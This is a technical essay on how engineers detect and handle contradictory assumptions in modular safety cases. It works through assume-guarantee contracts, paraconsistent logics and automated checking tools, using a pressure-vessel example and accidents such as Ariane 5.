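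Context lower down in an argument can also limit the support for a goal. *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, by Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, describes a trial of Kelly's method by a group of aerospace companies. In one example, a goal states that the computer keeps its applications separate, but context further down restricts the supporting argument to two partitions, p and q. The argument would not cover an application in a third partition, although the goal itself states no limit.

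Fenn and colleagues also found it unrealistic to expect the contexts of two modules to match. An operating system's module may refer to operating modes that the applications' module never mentions, and this does no harm. But both contexts must be able to be true at the same time, or the combined argument is unsound. The companies had trouble recording this in the table that Kelly proposed for contracts, which had no place for the reasoning connecting one goal to another. They proposed writing the contract as a GSN argument instead, and version 3 allows both forms.

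In an example from SCSC, one module needs a property to hold seven days a week, but the module offering support covers only Monday to Friday. The contract between them is invalid, even if the argument for those five days is good.

An obvious repair is to add a module for the weekend. The two modules would together cover the whole week, but their assumptions, "it is a weekday" and "it is the weekend", cannot both be true, so a strict consistency check would reject a sound argument. The author can avoid this by arguing by cases and including the relevant condition in each goal ("on weekdays, the property holds").

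Joining three modules requires more care. SCSC's sample contract includes a claim that the context of the goals in modules B and C is consistent with the context of the goal they support in module A. If a reviewer checks B against A and then C against A, the vessel's safety case passes even though it contains a contradiction, because V1 and V2 are each compatible with V3. Kelly would join two modules first and then join the result to the third. This finds the contradiction only if the combined module's interface still lists both V1 and V3.

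Kelly admits that the consistency step is hard to carry out, though it is easy to state. Assumptions can be in the evidence as well as in the diagram. For instance, a failure analysis in one module may treat two parts of a system as independent, while a system model in another module shows that one part depends on the other.

### Joining assumptions and guarantees

Computer scientists have a more exact way to join components, called assume-guarantee contracts. These describe components, whereas a GSN contract connects arguments. Each assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G), where A is the set of behaviours in which the component's assumption is true and G is the set in which its guarantee is true. A component meets the contract if all its behaviours in A are also in G.

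It is convenient to add every behaviour outside A to G. This does not change which components meet the contract, because the contract required nothing of them outside A anyway. *Composition and Merging of Assume-Guarantee Contracts Are Tensor Products* (2024) builds this into the definition, so the guarantee holds automatically whenever the assumption is false. With both contracts in this form, *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the standard rule for joining them:

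G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ not(G₁ ∩ G₂)

Here ∩ means "in both sets", ∪ means "in at least one of them", and "not" means every behaviour outside the set.

The joint guarantee is both guarantees together, but the joint assumption need not include everything the two components assume. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) explains that one component's guarantee may already satisfy part of the other's assumption, so the outside world does not have to satisfy that part. The second part of the formula for A allows for this.

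Suppose the scrubber cleans the gas if it has electricity, and a generator provides electricity if it has fuel. The joint assumption works out as follows:

1. A₁ ∩ A₂ contains the behaviours with both electricity and fuel.
2. The behaviours that break a guarantee are those with fuel but no electricity, and those with electricity but uncleaned gas.
3. Fuel with electricity and fuel without electricity together cover every behaviour with fuel.
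4. So A is "there is fuel, or the scrubber has electricity and fails to clean the gas".

A scrubber that meets its contract never does the latter, and the generator's guarantee satisfies the scrubber's assumption about electricity, so the company only has to supply fuel.

### When the assumptions exclude each other

If A₁ and A₂ exclude each other, A₁ ∩ A₂ is empty, and the formula reduces to

A = not(G₁ ∩ G₂) = not G

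Every behaviour that satisfies the joint assumption therefore violates the joint guarantee. No environment that the joint contract accepts can give both guarantees.

The vessel shows what this means in practice. During a runaway, one contract has the assumption that the valve opens and the guarantee that the vessel does not burst. The other has the assumption that the valve stays shut and the guarantee that no gas escapes. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) gives a version of the formula for guarantees written in the ordinary way, and for these two contracts the joint assumption is:

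- the valve opens and the vessel bursts anyway, or
- the valve stays shut and gas escapes anyway.

The combined contract therefore applies only when one of the two accidents has already happened despite a guarantee, so it provides no useful information about a plant whose components work.

In this field, a contract is "consistent" if at least one component can meet it, and "compatible" if at least one environment can satisfy its assumption. Two contracts are compatible if their joint contract is. A program that tests only whether the joint assumption A is empty would pass the vessel's contracts, because A contains the two accidents. A better test is whether any behaviour lies in both A and G. From the formulas above,

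A ∩ G = A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ G₁ ∩ G₂

so the test looks for a situation in which both assumptions and both guarantees are true. For the vessel during a runaway, there is none.

### Components that rely on each other

Two components can depend on each other. Rushby's *Modular Certification* gives the example of an aircraft's engine controller and its thrust reverser, which redirects the engine's thrust to slow the aircraft. Engineers certify each one using assumptions about what the other does, and Rushby asks how this apparently circular reasoning can be sound.

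Links between modules can form a loop without making the argument circular. For example, module B may support one branch of module A while a different branch of A supports something in B. Kelly and SCSC allow this, provided that no goal ends up supporting itself.

If two contracts are truly circular, with each assuming what the other guarantees, they don't by themselves prove that either guarantee is true. Suppose one component guarantees P if Q is true, and the other guarantees Q if P is true. Both contracts hold even when P and Q are both false. The formula for joining contracts correctly gives "P or Q" as the joint assumption, so someone still has to show that at least one of them is true.

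Time can break the circle. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), in *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, describe a self-steering passenger ferry in which a motion planner chooses the next target position and a positioning system moves the ferry there. The planner's contract includes the assumption that the ferry reaches its targets, and the positioning system's contract includes the assumption that it receives a target. A sound argument for such a pair could run:

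1. The ferry starts in a safe position with a safe first target.
2. If the ferry has reached every target so far, the planner's next target is safe.
3. If every target so far has been safe, the positioning system brings the ferry safely to the latest one.
4. Therefore the ferry is safe at every later step.

This is a proof by induction. Each guarantee depends only on what the other component has already done, so no step relies on itself. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) uses the same method for two controllers and requires a starting state that is acceptable to both. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) writes the time into each assumption, so the components don't need a fixed order.

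Promises that something will eventually happen are harder to justify. Suppose the planner promises to send its first target once the positioning system reports ready, and the positioning system promises to report ready once it has a target. If both wait forever, neither breaks its promise. *TaDA Live* (2019), which deals with programs that run at the same time, prevents this by ranking their obligations in layers. While a program still has an obligation, its proof may rely only on other programs' obligations in strictly lower layers, so two programs cannot each wait for the other.

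### Components built for an unknown system

When a supplier does not know which system a component will go into, the car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, calls the component a "safety element out of context". The supplier guesses what the surroundings will be like and writes the guesses down as assumptions, and the company that installs the component checks them. Sljivo, Gallina and colleagues, in *Tool-Supported Safety-Relevant Component Reuse*, describe two conditions for this check when several components make up a system:

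- The other components and the system's own assumptions must together satisfy every component's assumptions, apart from those of weak contracts that do not apply.
- In those surroundings, the components' guarantees must together imply the system's guarantee.

Graydon and Bate argue that a supplier cannot tell which of a component's properties matter for safety. Their example is a program that estimates the fuel level in a heavy road vehicle. The program has no mass or energy, so it cannot hurt anyone directly. But a wrong estimate could lead the driver to run out of fuel, and some large vehicles are hard to control without engine power. Whether a wrong estimate is dangerous therefore depends on the vehicle.

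The supplier may also leave out a fact that seemed unimportant. For example, briefly blocking interrupts, the signals that make a processor switch to an urgent task, may be harmless in one system and dangerous in another. Even if the contract is complete, the evidence behind it may not apply to the customer's system. If the customer compiles the same source code for a different processor, the functional tests have to be run again, because the compiler or its settings could introduce a fault.

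Graydon and Bate would let a customer reuse the supplier's argument if three conditions hold: the component's assumed safety requirements cover the new system's actual ones, the system satisfies the recorded assumptions, and a fresh analysis finds nothing else in the new setting that undermines the evidence. They also suggest splitting the supplier's argument into two parts. One would contain evidence that stays valid everywhere, such as a review showing that the test plan covers the requirements. The other would be a template with gaps for results that each customer must produce.

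The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996 shows why the third condition matters. According to the official inquiry report of July 1996, the fault was in the unit that measured the rocket's position and movement. Its software, which came from Ariane 4, converted a number related to horizontal speed into a format that could hold values only up to 32,767. Engineers had left this conversion unprotected against larger values because Ariane 4's flight path kept the number well within the limit.

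Ariane 5 followed a different path and gained horizontal speed about five times as fast. Less than 40 seconds into the flight sequence, the number became too large and the unit shut down. The backup unit had just failed in the same way, because it ran the same software. The main computer then treated an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles sharply. The rocket veered off course and broke up.

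The software's behaviour can be written as a contract that guarantees correct flight data, assuming the number stays within the limit. This contract was true on both Ariane 4 and Ariane 5, but its assumption was false on Ariane 5. Comparing documents would probably not have revealed this. The inquiry found that the unit's specification did not include Ariane 5's flight path, so the statement that would have contradicted the assumption was missing.

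### Can engineers assure safety piece by piece?

In *Is Current Incremental Safety Assurance Sound?* (2015), Cassano, Grigorova and colleagues give two arguments that engineers cannot assure a changed system by examining only the part that changed.

Safety arguments rely on rules with exceptions, so two good arguments may not form a good argument when joined. For example, one module might contain the argument that a gas detector is silent, so there is probably no leak. Another might contain the argument that maintenance staff have disconnected the detector, so it cannot cause a false alarm. The premises are compatible, but the disconnection removes the reason to believe there is no leak. Checking that assumptions do not contradict one another is therefore necessary but not enough.

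Their other reason is that safety is a property of the whole system. For example, General Motors recalled 2.6 million cars because a small part inside the ignition switch did not provide enough resistance to hold the key in place. The switch could slip from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving, which turned off the engine and, in some cases, disabled the power steering, anti-lock brakes and airbags. Some of the resulting crashes were fatal.

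Cassano and colleagues think the car's software probably relied on the assumption that a car in "accessory" mode is parked. Turning off the airbags makes sense in a parked car, because an airbag that inflates by accident could injure someone getting in or out. The weak switch made the assumption false. The engineers who worked on the switch had apparently judged it as a mechanical part, and one later testified that the car was "safe" because the driver could still steer it to the side of the road.

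The other example is an all-metal hip implant that a Johnson & Johnson company introduced in 2005. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared it without clinical trials because it was similar enough to an earlier implant made of metal and plastic. The all-metal implant eroded and released metal particles into patients' blood and tissue. Its chain of predecessors included 95 devices over more than five decades. Even if each device closely resembled the one before, the last could differ greatly from the first.

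Kelly had already answered part of this criticism in 2001, calling it a misconception that modular safety cases cannot deal with the behaviour of a whole system. A safety case can include modules about how the parts interact. The scheme in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* does this systematically, with one module for each component and another for each link between an assumption and whatever satisfies it. For GM's cars, one link would have connected the software's assumption that the car is parked to a guarantee that the key cannot slip while the car is being driven. Anyone who changed the switch would then have had to justify that guarantee again.

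McGeorge and Glomsrud tried to write a single undivided safety case for their ferry and found it impractical. It needed too many elements and connections, and the companies involved did not necessarily want to share all their details with one another. In their modular version, reviewers ask one question about each contract and one about each link:

- Could the guarantee fail even if all the assumptions are true?
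- Could the supporting statement be true while the assumption that depends on it is false?

The ferry's published outline shows how the second question helps. The motion planner's contract includes the assumption that the planner receives "all" estimated data about obstacles, but the sensing system's guarantee is only that it provides such data. If the sensing system omitted a kayak, the guarantee as worded could still be true while the assumption was false.

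These questions can also expose contradictory assumptions. If two components require opposite conditions in their surroundings, no set of true statements can satisfy both, so at least one link must fail. But different experts may review the two links, and each may find the one they review plausible, so someone still has to compare the statements that the links rely on.

Cassano and colleagues agree with Kelly on more than their paper's title suggests. They do not want engineers to start from scratch after every change, which they consider unaffordable in the car and medical industries. They call for explicit safety cases, ways to trace the effects of a change, and principles based on assumptions and guarantees, which were also Kelly's starting point.

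Researchers disagree about when a module can be reused safely. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* allows reuse without further checks if the module's assumptions have not changed, whereas Graydon and Bate require a new analysis of the whole system. The more permissive rule is safe only if the list of assumptions is complete. Its proponents leave that judgment to experts, and McGeorge and Glomsrud acknowledge that the knowledge needed to make it comes only from assuring the full system.

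Testing the assembled system can reveal some of the assumptions missing from the list. *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design and Simulation-based Verification* (2024) combines contracts with simulations because the ferry's behaviour depends on how its components interact. The inquiry into the Ariane 5 accident supports this approach. When investigators ran the measuring unit's software in a simulation with the rocket's actual flight path, it failed as it had in flight.

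## Can a logic tolerate the contradiction?

Engineers who find a contradiction between two parts of a safety case cannot always remove it at once, for example because the parts belong to different companies. In classical logic, contradictory premises entail everything, so the engineers could conclude nothing useful in the meantime. A "paraconsistent" logic lacks this feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) gives a practical reason for wanting one: large databases often contain contradictions, either from typing mistakes or from combining several sources, and no method is sure to remove them all. People can use such a logic without believing that any contradiction is true.

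The assumptions about the vessel during a runaway are a good test of these methods. V1 is that the valve opens whenever the pressure reaches 8 bar, V2 is that it never opens, and V3 is that a runaway takes the pressure above 8 bar. Suppose everyone also agrees that the vessel does not burst if the pressure stays below 8 bar or the valve opens, and that no gas escapes through a valve that stays shut. The top claim requires both that the vessel does not burst and that no gas escapes.

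### Consistent subsets

In *On inference from inconsistent premisses*, Rescher and Manor (1970) reason from the maximal consistent subsets of a contradictory set of premises. Such a subset is consistent, but adding any other premise from the set would make it contradictory. V1, V2 and V3 have three such subsets, each leaving out one assumption.

| Subset | What happens in a runaway | Does it support "no burst"? | Does it support "no escape"? |
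|---|---|---|---|
| V1 and V2 | The pressure stays below 8 bar and the valve stays shut | Yes | Yes |
| V1 and V3 | The pressure passes 8 bar and the valve opens | Yes | No |
| V2 and V3 | The pressure passes 8 bar and the valve stays shut | No | Yes |

A "weak" consequence follows from at least one of the subsets, and an "inevitable" consequence follows from all of them. Rescher and Manor consider the weak consequences too broad, because they can contradict one another, and the inevitable ones too narrow.

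The vessel shows both problems. "The valve opens" and "the valve stays shut" are both weak consequences. So is the top claim, because V1 and V2 together support both of its parts. That support depends on leaving out V3, the assumption that makes a runaway dangerous. The inevitable consequences are safer but much less informative. One is that the valve does not open below 8 bar. Another is that the company will avoid at least one of the two accidents, which it already knew from the conditional claims.

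A stricter rule would accept a statement only if some subset supports it and none supports its negation. This rule can never accept both a statement and its negation. The same is true of four of the five relations that Batens (2003) compares in *A Strengthening of the Rescher–Manor Consequence Relations*. But the rule accepts the vessel's top claim if nobody has written down that gas escapes when the valve opens. Once someone adds that fact, V1 and V3 support the claim's negation, and the rule no longer accepts it. An author could therefore pass this test by leaving out unfavourable facts.

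Rescher and Manor compromise by preferring some subsets and accepting whatever follows from every preferred subset. The company has good reason to prefer the two containing V3, since the case is supposed to cover runaways, but neither supports the top claim. If tests also show that the valve opens reliably, only the subset containing V1 and V3 remains, and the company learns that the vessel will not burst but that the company has to deal with the gas. This is useful, but the company has now rejected V2, so it is no longer tolerating a contradiction.

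### Statements from different standpoints

Stanisław Jaśkowski's *A propositional calculus for inconsistent deductive systems* (1948) treats contradictory premises as statements made by different participants in a discussion. Each participant is consistent but may contradict the others. De Martin Polo's *Discussive Logic* quotes Jaśkowski's suggestion that an "impartial arbiter" would understand each statement A as "it is possible that A". A statement then holds in the discussion if it is true from at least one participant's standpoint.

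Suppose the overpressure team believes V1 and V3, and the toxic-release team believes V2 and V3. "The valve opens" and "the valve stays shut" both hold in their discussion, but "the vessel is unbreakable" does not, because neither team believes it. *On Paracomplete Versions of Jaśkowski's Discussive Logic* (Mruczek-Nasieniewska, Petrukhin and Shangin, 2024) explains why. If P and Q both come up in a discussion, different people may have put them forward, so it does not follow that anyone put forward "P and Q".

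The drawback is that nobody can join the two teams' conclusions with "and", as conjunctive support requires. One team has shown that the vessel does not burst and the other that no gas escapes, but the logic does not allow the conclusion that both are true. A safety case for 200 hazards could end without a top claim, leaving 200 separate claims that are each true from somebody's standpoint.

Some good reasoning also becomes impossible. If a valve engineer contributes V1 and a hazard analyst contributes V3, nobody can combine them to conclude that the valve opens. Jaśkowski's remedy was a special conditional, "if some participant states that A, then B". V1 would become "if anyone states that the pressure reaches 8 bar, the valve opens". The conclusion then follows, but the new V1 is an odd claim, because the valve responds to the pressure itself rather than to what anyone states about it.

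In 1949 Jaśkowski added a special "and", under which "P and Q" means "P, and it is possible that Q". It can join statements from different participants, but it is weaker than an ordinary "and". The vessel's top claim would mean that the vessel does not burst and that, from somebody's standpoint, no gas escapes, which is too weak to show that the neighbours are safe.

A safety case needs something closer to Mruczek-Nasieniewska and colleagues' stricter model of discussion, in which a conclusion can require every participant's agreement. They compare this to the veto in the United Nations Security Council. Claims that everyone accepts are safe to combine, but each of the vessel's teams would veto the other's assumption about the valve, so only V3 would remain.

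### Separate compartments

Brown and Priest (2004), in *Chunk and permeate, a paraconsistent inference strategy. Part I*, divide the premises into compartments and let only chosen conclusions pass between them. They apply this to the early calculus, in which mathematicians treated an infinitely small quantity as both zero and not zero. To find the slope of the curve y = x², for example, they considered a tiny change d in x:

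1. The slope is ((x + d)² − x²) / d.
2. Multiplying out the top gives (2xd + d²) / d.
3. Dividing by d gives 2x + d. This requires that d is not zero.
4. Setting d to zero gives 2x.

The first three steps belong in a compartment where d is not zero, and the last step belongs in one where d is zero. Only the result "the slope is 2x + d" passes from the first compartment to the second. The statement "d is not zero" does not pass, so each compartment remains consistent.

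*Chunk and permeate II* (Brown and Priest, 2015) applies the method to Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom. In the physics of the time, an electron circling a nucleus should have radiated energy until the atom collapsed. Bohr assumed that certain orbits were stable. But physicists still needed the older theory to interpret measurements of the light that atoms give off, so Brown and Priest put the two theories in separate compartments. Bohr's model worked well. He calculated a constant of 3.1 × 10¹⁵ for hydrogen's spectrum, about 6 per cent below the measured value of 3.29 × 10¹⁵.

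The vessel's safety case fits this scheme easily. One compartment contains V1 and V3, and another contains V2 and V3. A third receives only the conclusions "the vessel does not burst" and "no gas escapes". These are compatible, so the third compartment is consistent and yields the top claim. But this repeats the original mistake of passing each branch's goal upwards without its assumption. If the company avoids the mistake by allowing only conditional claims to pass, such as "if the valve opens, the vessel does not burst", the top claim no longer follows.

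The company could not leave the choice of what passes to a program that checks for consistency. Brown and Priest show that if every sentence consistent with the receiving compartment may enter it, explosion can return. In the vessel's case it would happen like this:

1. The toxic-release compartment contains "the valve stays shut".
2. In classical logic, a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. So this compartment also contains "if the valve opens, the vessel is unbreakable".
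3. That sentence is consistent with the overpressure compartment, so it passes.
4. The overpressure compartment contains "the valve opens". It follows there that the vessel is unbreakable.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inconsistent Mathematics* raises the more basic objection that anyone who believes a conclusion reached through compartments should believe all of the premises equally. An ordinary argument that uses the premises together should therefore eventually be available. On this view, the method describes how people discover results rather than how they justify them.

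Both historical examples fit the objection. Mathematicians later found consistent ways to do calculus with infinitely small quantities, and physicists eventually replaced Bohr's model. Until then, both groups could check many results by other means, such as measuring spectra. The chemical company cannot test its top claim by causing thousands of runaway reactions and counting the accidents, which is one reason it needs a sound argument.

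### Labels that record the assumptions

In 1986 the computer scientist Johan de Kleer published assumption-based truth maintenance, a method for programs that explore many alternatives at once. The program labels each conclusion with the smallest sets of assumptions that yield it. It also records each set it finds contradictory, which de Kleer called a "nogood", and removes any set that contains a nogood from the labels.

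The program joins two conclusions with "and" by combining each set in one label with each set in the other, then removing the contradictory combinations. The labels for a runaway depend on whether the company treats V3 as an assumption or an established fact.

| Conclusion | Label if V3 is an assumption | Label if V3 is a fact |
|---|---|---|
| The vessel does not burst | {V1} | {V1} |
| No gas escapes through the valve | {V2} | {V2} |
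| The valve opens | {V1, V3} | {V1} |
| No burst and no escape (needed for the top claim) | {V1, V2} | Empty |
| *Recorded contradiction* | {V1, V2, V3} | {V1, V2} |

If V3 is an assumption, the top claim still has a label, but the recorded contradiction shows that anyone who relies on V1 and V2 must reject V3. If V3 is a fact, the label is empty, so no consistent set of assumptions supports the top claim. A reviewer can use this result directly because the program keeps the conditions on each conclusion when it joins them.

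Labels also show when contradictory assumptions are harmless. In the example of the lost steel records, the claim that the wall holds 12 bar would have two sets in its label, {steel P} and {steel Q}. The two assumptions contradict each other, but the program keeps both sets because either one is enough to support the claim. The label does not show whether either assumption is true, so the company still needs evidence that the wall is made of one of those two steels.

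The program can remove only the contradictions it detects. If someone enters V1 and V2 as unrelated sentences, with no rule that a valve cannot be both open and shut, the top claim will keep the label {V1, V2} even when V3 is a fact.

### Living with inconsistency in software projects

Nuseibeh, Easterbrook and Russo, in *Making Inconsistency Respectable in Software Development*, argue that trying to keep all of a project's documents consistent at all times is counterproductive. It can force teams to settle design questions too early. An inconsistency can also be informative, since it often shows where developers have misunderstood one another. When a team cannot resolve one immediately, Nuseibeh and colleagues suggest four other options:

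- **Ignore it**, if fixing it would take too much effort for the small risk involved.
- **Defer it**, and mark the affected parts while work continues.
- **Circumvent it**, by changing the consistency rule if the rule was wrong or needs an exception.
- **Ameliorate it**, by reducing the harm without removing the inconsistency.

They base this partly on case studies of NASA software. In one, on software for the International Space Station, a flowchart no longer matched the text of a specification about 300 pages long. A typical review of the document raised several hundred issues, and addressing them all would have cost too much. The developers kept the flowchart as an overview and added a note that the text takes precedence.

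Another study concerned a deep-space probe with a main processor and a backup. If a fault occurred within three seconds of the end of a critical sequence, the main processor would repeat the last part. The backup was supposed to do the same, but by then it had suspended itself. A short delay at the end of each sequence would make this harmless, but nobody had designed the sequences yet. The researchers recommended deferring the problem and recorded that someone would have to return to it.

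Nuseibeh and colleagues conclude that undetected inconsistencies cause the most problems, and that developers can tolerate known ones if they manage them carefully. For the vessel, deferral would let the two teams keep working while the company decides whether to install a scrubber, as long as V1, V2 and the top claim all carry a warning.

### Must an argument have consistent premises?

Argumentation theory is the study of how arguments attack and defend one another. In work based on classical logic, an argument's premises must usually be consistent and all needed for the conclusion. D'Agostino and Modgil, in *Classical Logic, Argument and Dialectic*, object that checking these conditions in advance takes too much computation for real reasoners. In ordinary debate, an opponent usually exposes inconsistent premises by supposing them for the sake of argument and deriving a contradiction.

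A reviewer of the vessel's safety case could do the same: "Suppose V1, V2 and V3 are all true during a runaway. Then the valve both opens and stays shut, so they cannot all be true." The reviewer does not have to believe any of the three assumptions. Because the reviewer only supposed them, the author cannot reply by attacking them and has to withdraw or narrow one instead.

Arieli and Strasser, in *On Minimality and Consistency Tolerance in Logical Argumentation Frameworks*, prove that researchers can drop the consistency requirement without changing which conclusions are acceptable if two conditions hold. An argument like the reviewer's must defeat any argument with contradictory premises, and no argument may attack the reviewer's in return. In their example where the second condition fails, an argument from a contradiction about one subject counters the argument against it, and a sound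 claim about an unrelated subject is no longer among the most securely accepted conclusions.

Authors may therefore put forward contradictory premises, but reviewers should reject the arguments that depend on them. The requirement still applies to a finished safety case, but reviewers enforce it.

### Drafts and finished safety cases

These methods help with drafting and diagnosis because they let a company keep the good work in each branch, find which assumptions conflict, and see what it can still conclude. Jaśkowski observed that scientists use some "working hypotheses" because they give correct predictions in certain cases, although nobody expects to accept them permanently. V2 is similar, since it is roughly right for ordinary batches.

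Leaving a contradiction in a finished safety case is harder to defend. Only three of the approaches yield the vessel's top claim during a runaway: the weak consequences, the stricter rule with its missing fact, and the unconditional compartments. All three do so by leaving out something that matters. A real runaway will have one pressure and one valve position, and the company has to show that the outcome is acceptable.

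Nuseibeh and colleagues found that "some inconsistencies never get fixed", even in software specifications that developers go on to use. A large safety case can have the same problem. Engineers who spent months correcting every mismatched drawing would have less time for serious hazards.

Both views are reasonable because they apply to different contradictions. The note on the space station's flowchart worked because it told readers to rely only on the text. Suppose the vessel's safety case includes an old drawing in which the valve opens at 9 bar. A note that the text takes precedence would leave the contradiction in the safety case, but no argument would depend on the drawing.

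A reviewer can test this by deleting one side of the contradiction and checking whether the top claim still has support throughout the system's stated use. Deleting the drawing leaves that support intact. Deleting V1 removes the protection against bursting, deleting V2 removes the protection against a gas release, and deleting V3 leaves runaways out of the case, so the company cannot leave the contradiction among V1, V2 and V3 in place.

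The test is also useful because people make excuses for inconsistencies. Nuseibeh and colleagues found that developers often responded to a reported inconsistency by explaining why it did not matter, and that it was hard to tell whether the debate that followed would be useful.

A contradiction that passes the test can become dangerous later. Ariane 5, for example, inherited an unprotected number conversion from Ariane 4. According to Nuseibeh and colleagues, the conversion contradicted a safety requirement that the software handle every error that could interrupt it. The developers of Ariane 4 had knowingly accepted the contradiction after a thorough risk analysis, but nobody repeated that analysis for Ariane 5. A note that excuses a contradiction should therefore state what makes it harmless, so that anyone who changes the system knows what to check again.

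## How are contradictory assumptions found in practice?

Safety case review still depends mainly on people reading the argument, which can take a long time. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMs as Judges* that a safety case for air traffic control may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Software can help compare assumptions once someone has put them into a form it can process.

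### What human reviewers find

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, examined three industrial safety cases, which covered a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly closer together vertically, a store for radioactive waste in Swiss clay, and air traffic management across all European airspace. Two team members separately read each argument and marked any faulty reasoning, then agreed on which comments described real fallacies.

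| Safety case | Found by reviewer A | Found by reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft spacing | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Waste store | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| European airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| All three | 27 | 26 | 8 | 45 |

Only 8 of the 45 fallacies were found by both reviewers. Part of the difference arose because one faulty inference appears 15 times in the aircraft spacing case, and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few. But counting that inference once still leaves only 5 shared fallacies out of 31. The team used two reviewers to find more fallacies, not to measure agreement, so these figures are only a rough guide.

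The study gives no count of contradictory assumptions. The resulting taxonomy has 33 kinds of fallacy but excludes errors of pure logic, because the team thought them unlikely in safety arguments. The nearest finding concerns a safety argument for European airspace that treated each region separately and left out the handover of aircraft between controllers in different regions. Both reviewers noticed the omission. A contradiction between statements many pages apart is probably harder to notice.

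### Rules that list forbidden combinations

Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, search for contradictions with a logic program. The method has four steps:

1. The author records each claim as a property of an object in an environment. "The ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment" has the software as its object and "fit for purpose" as its property.
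2. A plug-in translates the whole safety case into logical rules and facts.
3. Experts write rules listing combinations that must not occur together, such as "X is safe" with "X is hazardous", or "X has no vulnerabilities" with "X has residual security risks".
4. A solver called s(CASP) looks for any object in the safety case that matches a forbidden combination, and reports it.

One case study examines ArduCopter, open-source software that flies small drones. A rule in the study forbids using a reusable piece of argument written for level A, the strictest level of rigour for aviation software, alongside one written for level C, even if each piece is sound.

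Murugesan and colleagues demonstrate the check on ArduCopter and report positive feedback from people who write and evaluate safety cases. They do not count the contradictions it found or compare it with human reviewers, so the study shows that the method is workable but not how many contradictions it would catch.

In the vessel example, a rule that forbids assuming both "opens at 8 bar" and "never opens" for the same valve would flag V1 and V2. It would also flag them in a plant whose pressure never reaches 8 bar, where both can be true. An accurate rule needs V3 as a third condition. The notation allows this, but somebody has to foresee the combination, and anyone who had foreseen it would probably not have written the contradiction. Such rules are more useful when experts can write them once and apply them to many safety cases.

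### Checks against engineering models

Engineers can also compare the safety case with the models they already use. Cârlan, Petrișor and colleagues, in *Checkable Safety Cases*, link GSN elements to entries in a car's hazard list, safety requirements and design. Their example is a system that drives a car through city intersections. If an engineer adds a hazard to the list, the software warns that the safety case has no goal for it. If someone deletes a requirement, the software reports a broken link.

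The checks also cover assumptions. Each requirement in the example is claimed to hold only in the conditions the engineers designed the car for, and a GSN assumption links to the list of those conditions. When the list changes, someone has to check that the system is still safe. The car can also test while driving whether it is still within those conditions.

If assumptions are linked to a single model of the vessel and are all true in it, they are consistent. A reviewer with twenty assumptions then needs twenty comparisons with the model instead of 190 between pairs. A model of a runaway in the vessel would have to show the valve either open or shut, so V1 or V2 would fail to match it. But the model may be wrong, and the assumptions could then all match it and still be false of the plant.

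### Proofs that succeed for the wrong reason

Rushby (2013), in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, writes the safety argument in PVS, a program for checking proofs. He adds a condition to every premise, so that "birds can fly" becomes "birds can fly unless someone has challenged this premise". Reviewers can then mark a premise as challenged and see whether the proof of safety still succeeds.

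In Rushby's example, a system is safe if it handles each of its hazards. Reviewers worry that two of the hazards might occur together, so the developers add the combination as a new hazard, along with a premise that handling each hazard separately is enough to handle both together. When the reviewers turn that premise off, the proof fails. The developers add evidence from a similar system, but the reviewers doubt that too, and the proof fails again. Eventually the reviewers accept that at least one of the two lines of support is good, and the proof succeeds because either is enough.

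Contradictory premises can make this kind of exploration misleading. With V1, V2 and V3 all turned on, PVS could prove that the vessel is safe, since anything follows from a contradiction. If a reviewer turned off V3, the proof would still succeed because V1 and V2 support the top claim without it. The reviewer might then wrongly conclude that V3 was irrelevant.

Rushby therefore wants software to check that the premises in use do not contradict one another, whichever switches are on. One quick test is to have the software try to prove a false statement, such as 0 = 1. If it succeeds, the premises are contradictory, but failure doesn't show that they are consistent, because the proof may be too hard to find.

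Some solvers can also locate the contradiction. Rushby mentions Yices, which can produce an "unsat core", a subset of the statements that is contradictory on its own. In a safety case with 200 assumptions, this could narrow a reviewer's search to V1, V2 and V3.

### From pairs to the whole set

Comparing the vessel's assumptions in pairs would miss the contradiction. A better method is to use each assumption to narrow the possible values of a variable, then apply the remaining values to any other assumption that involves that variable. For the vessel, the variables are whether the pressure reaches 8 bar and whether the valve opens.

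1. V3 leaves only one possibility for the pressure: it reaches 8 bar.
2. V1 mentions the pressure, so it receives this restriction. Of the three combinations that V1 allows, only one remains: the pressure reaches 8 bar and the valve opens.
3. V2 mentions the valve, so it receives the restriction that the valve opens. But V2 allows only a valve that stays shut, so no possibility remains.

Each step involves only two assumptions, but the contradiction among all three comes out because the restrictions accumulate.

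This does not always work. Suppose three sub-arguments make these assumptions about a plant's cooling pumps:

- Exactly one of pumps A and B is running.
- Exactly one of pumps B and C is running.
- Exactly one of pumps A and C is running.

Each assumption on its own allows every pump to be either on or off, so passing restrictions from one assumption to another rules nothing out. But the three assumptions cannot all be true, because at least two of the pumps must be in the same state.

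The pump assumptions differ in that they form a loop. In 1983, Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis showed that when every pair of database tables agrees on its shared columns, one overall table is guaranteed to match them all if and only if the tables have an acyclic structure. An assumption is like a table with a row for each combination of values it allows. So if the structure is acyclic, and every assumption still allows at least one combination after all the restrictions have been passed on, the whole set is consistent.

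"Acyclic" here means that the assumptions fit into a tree in which those mentioning any given quantity are all connected, with no gaps. A reviewer can test for this by repeating two steps:

- Cross out any quantity that only one assumption mentions.
- Cross out any assumption whose remaining quantities all appear in another assumption.

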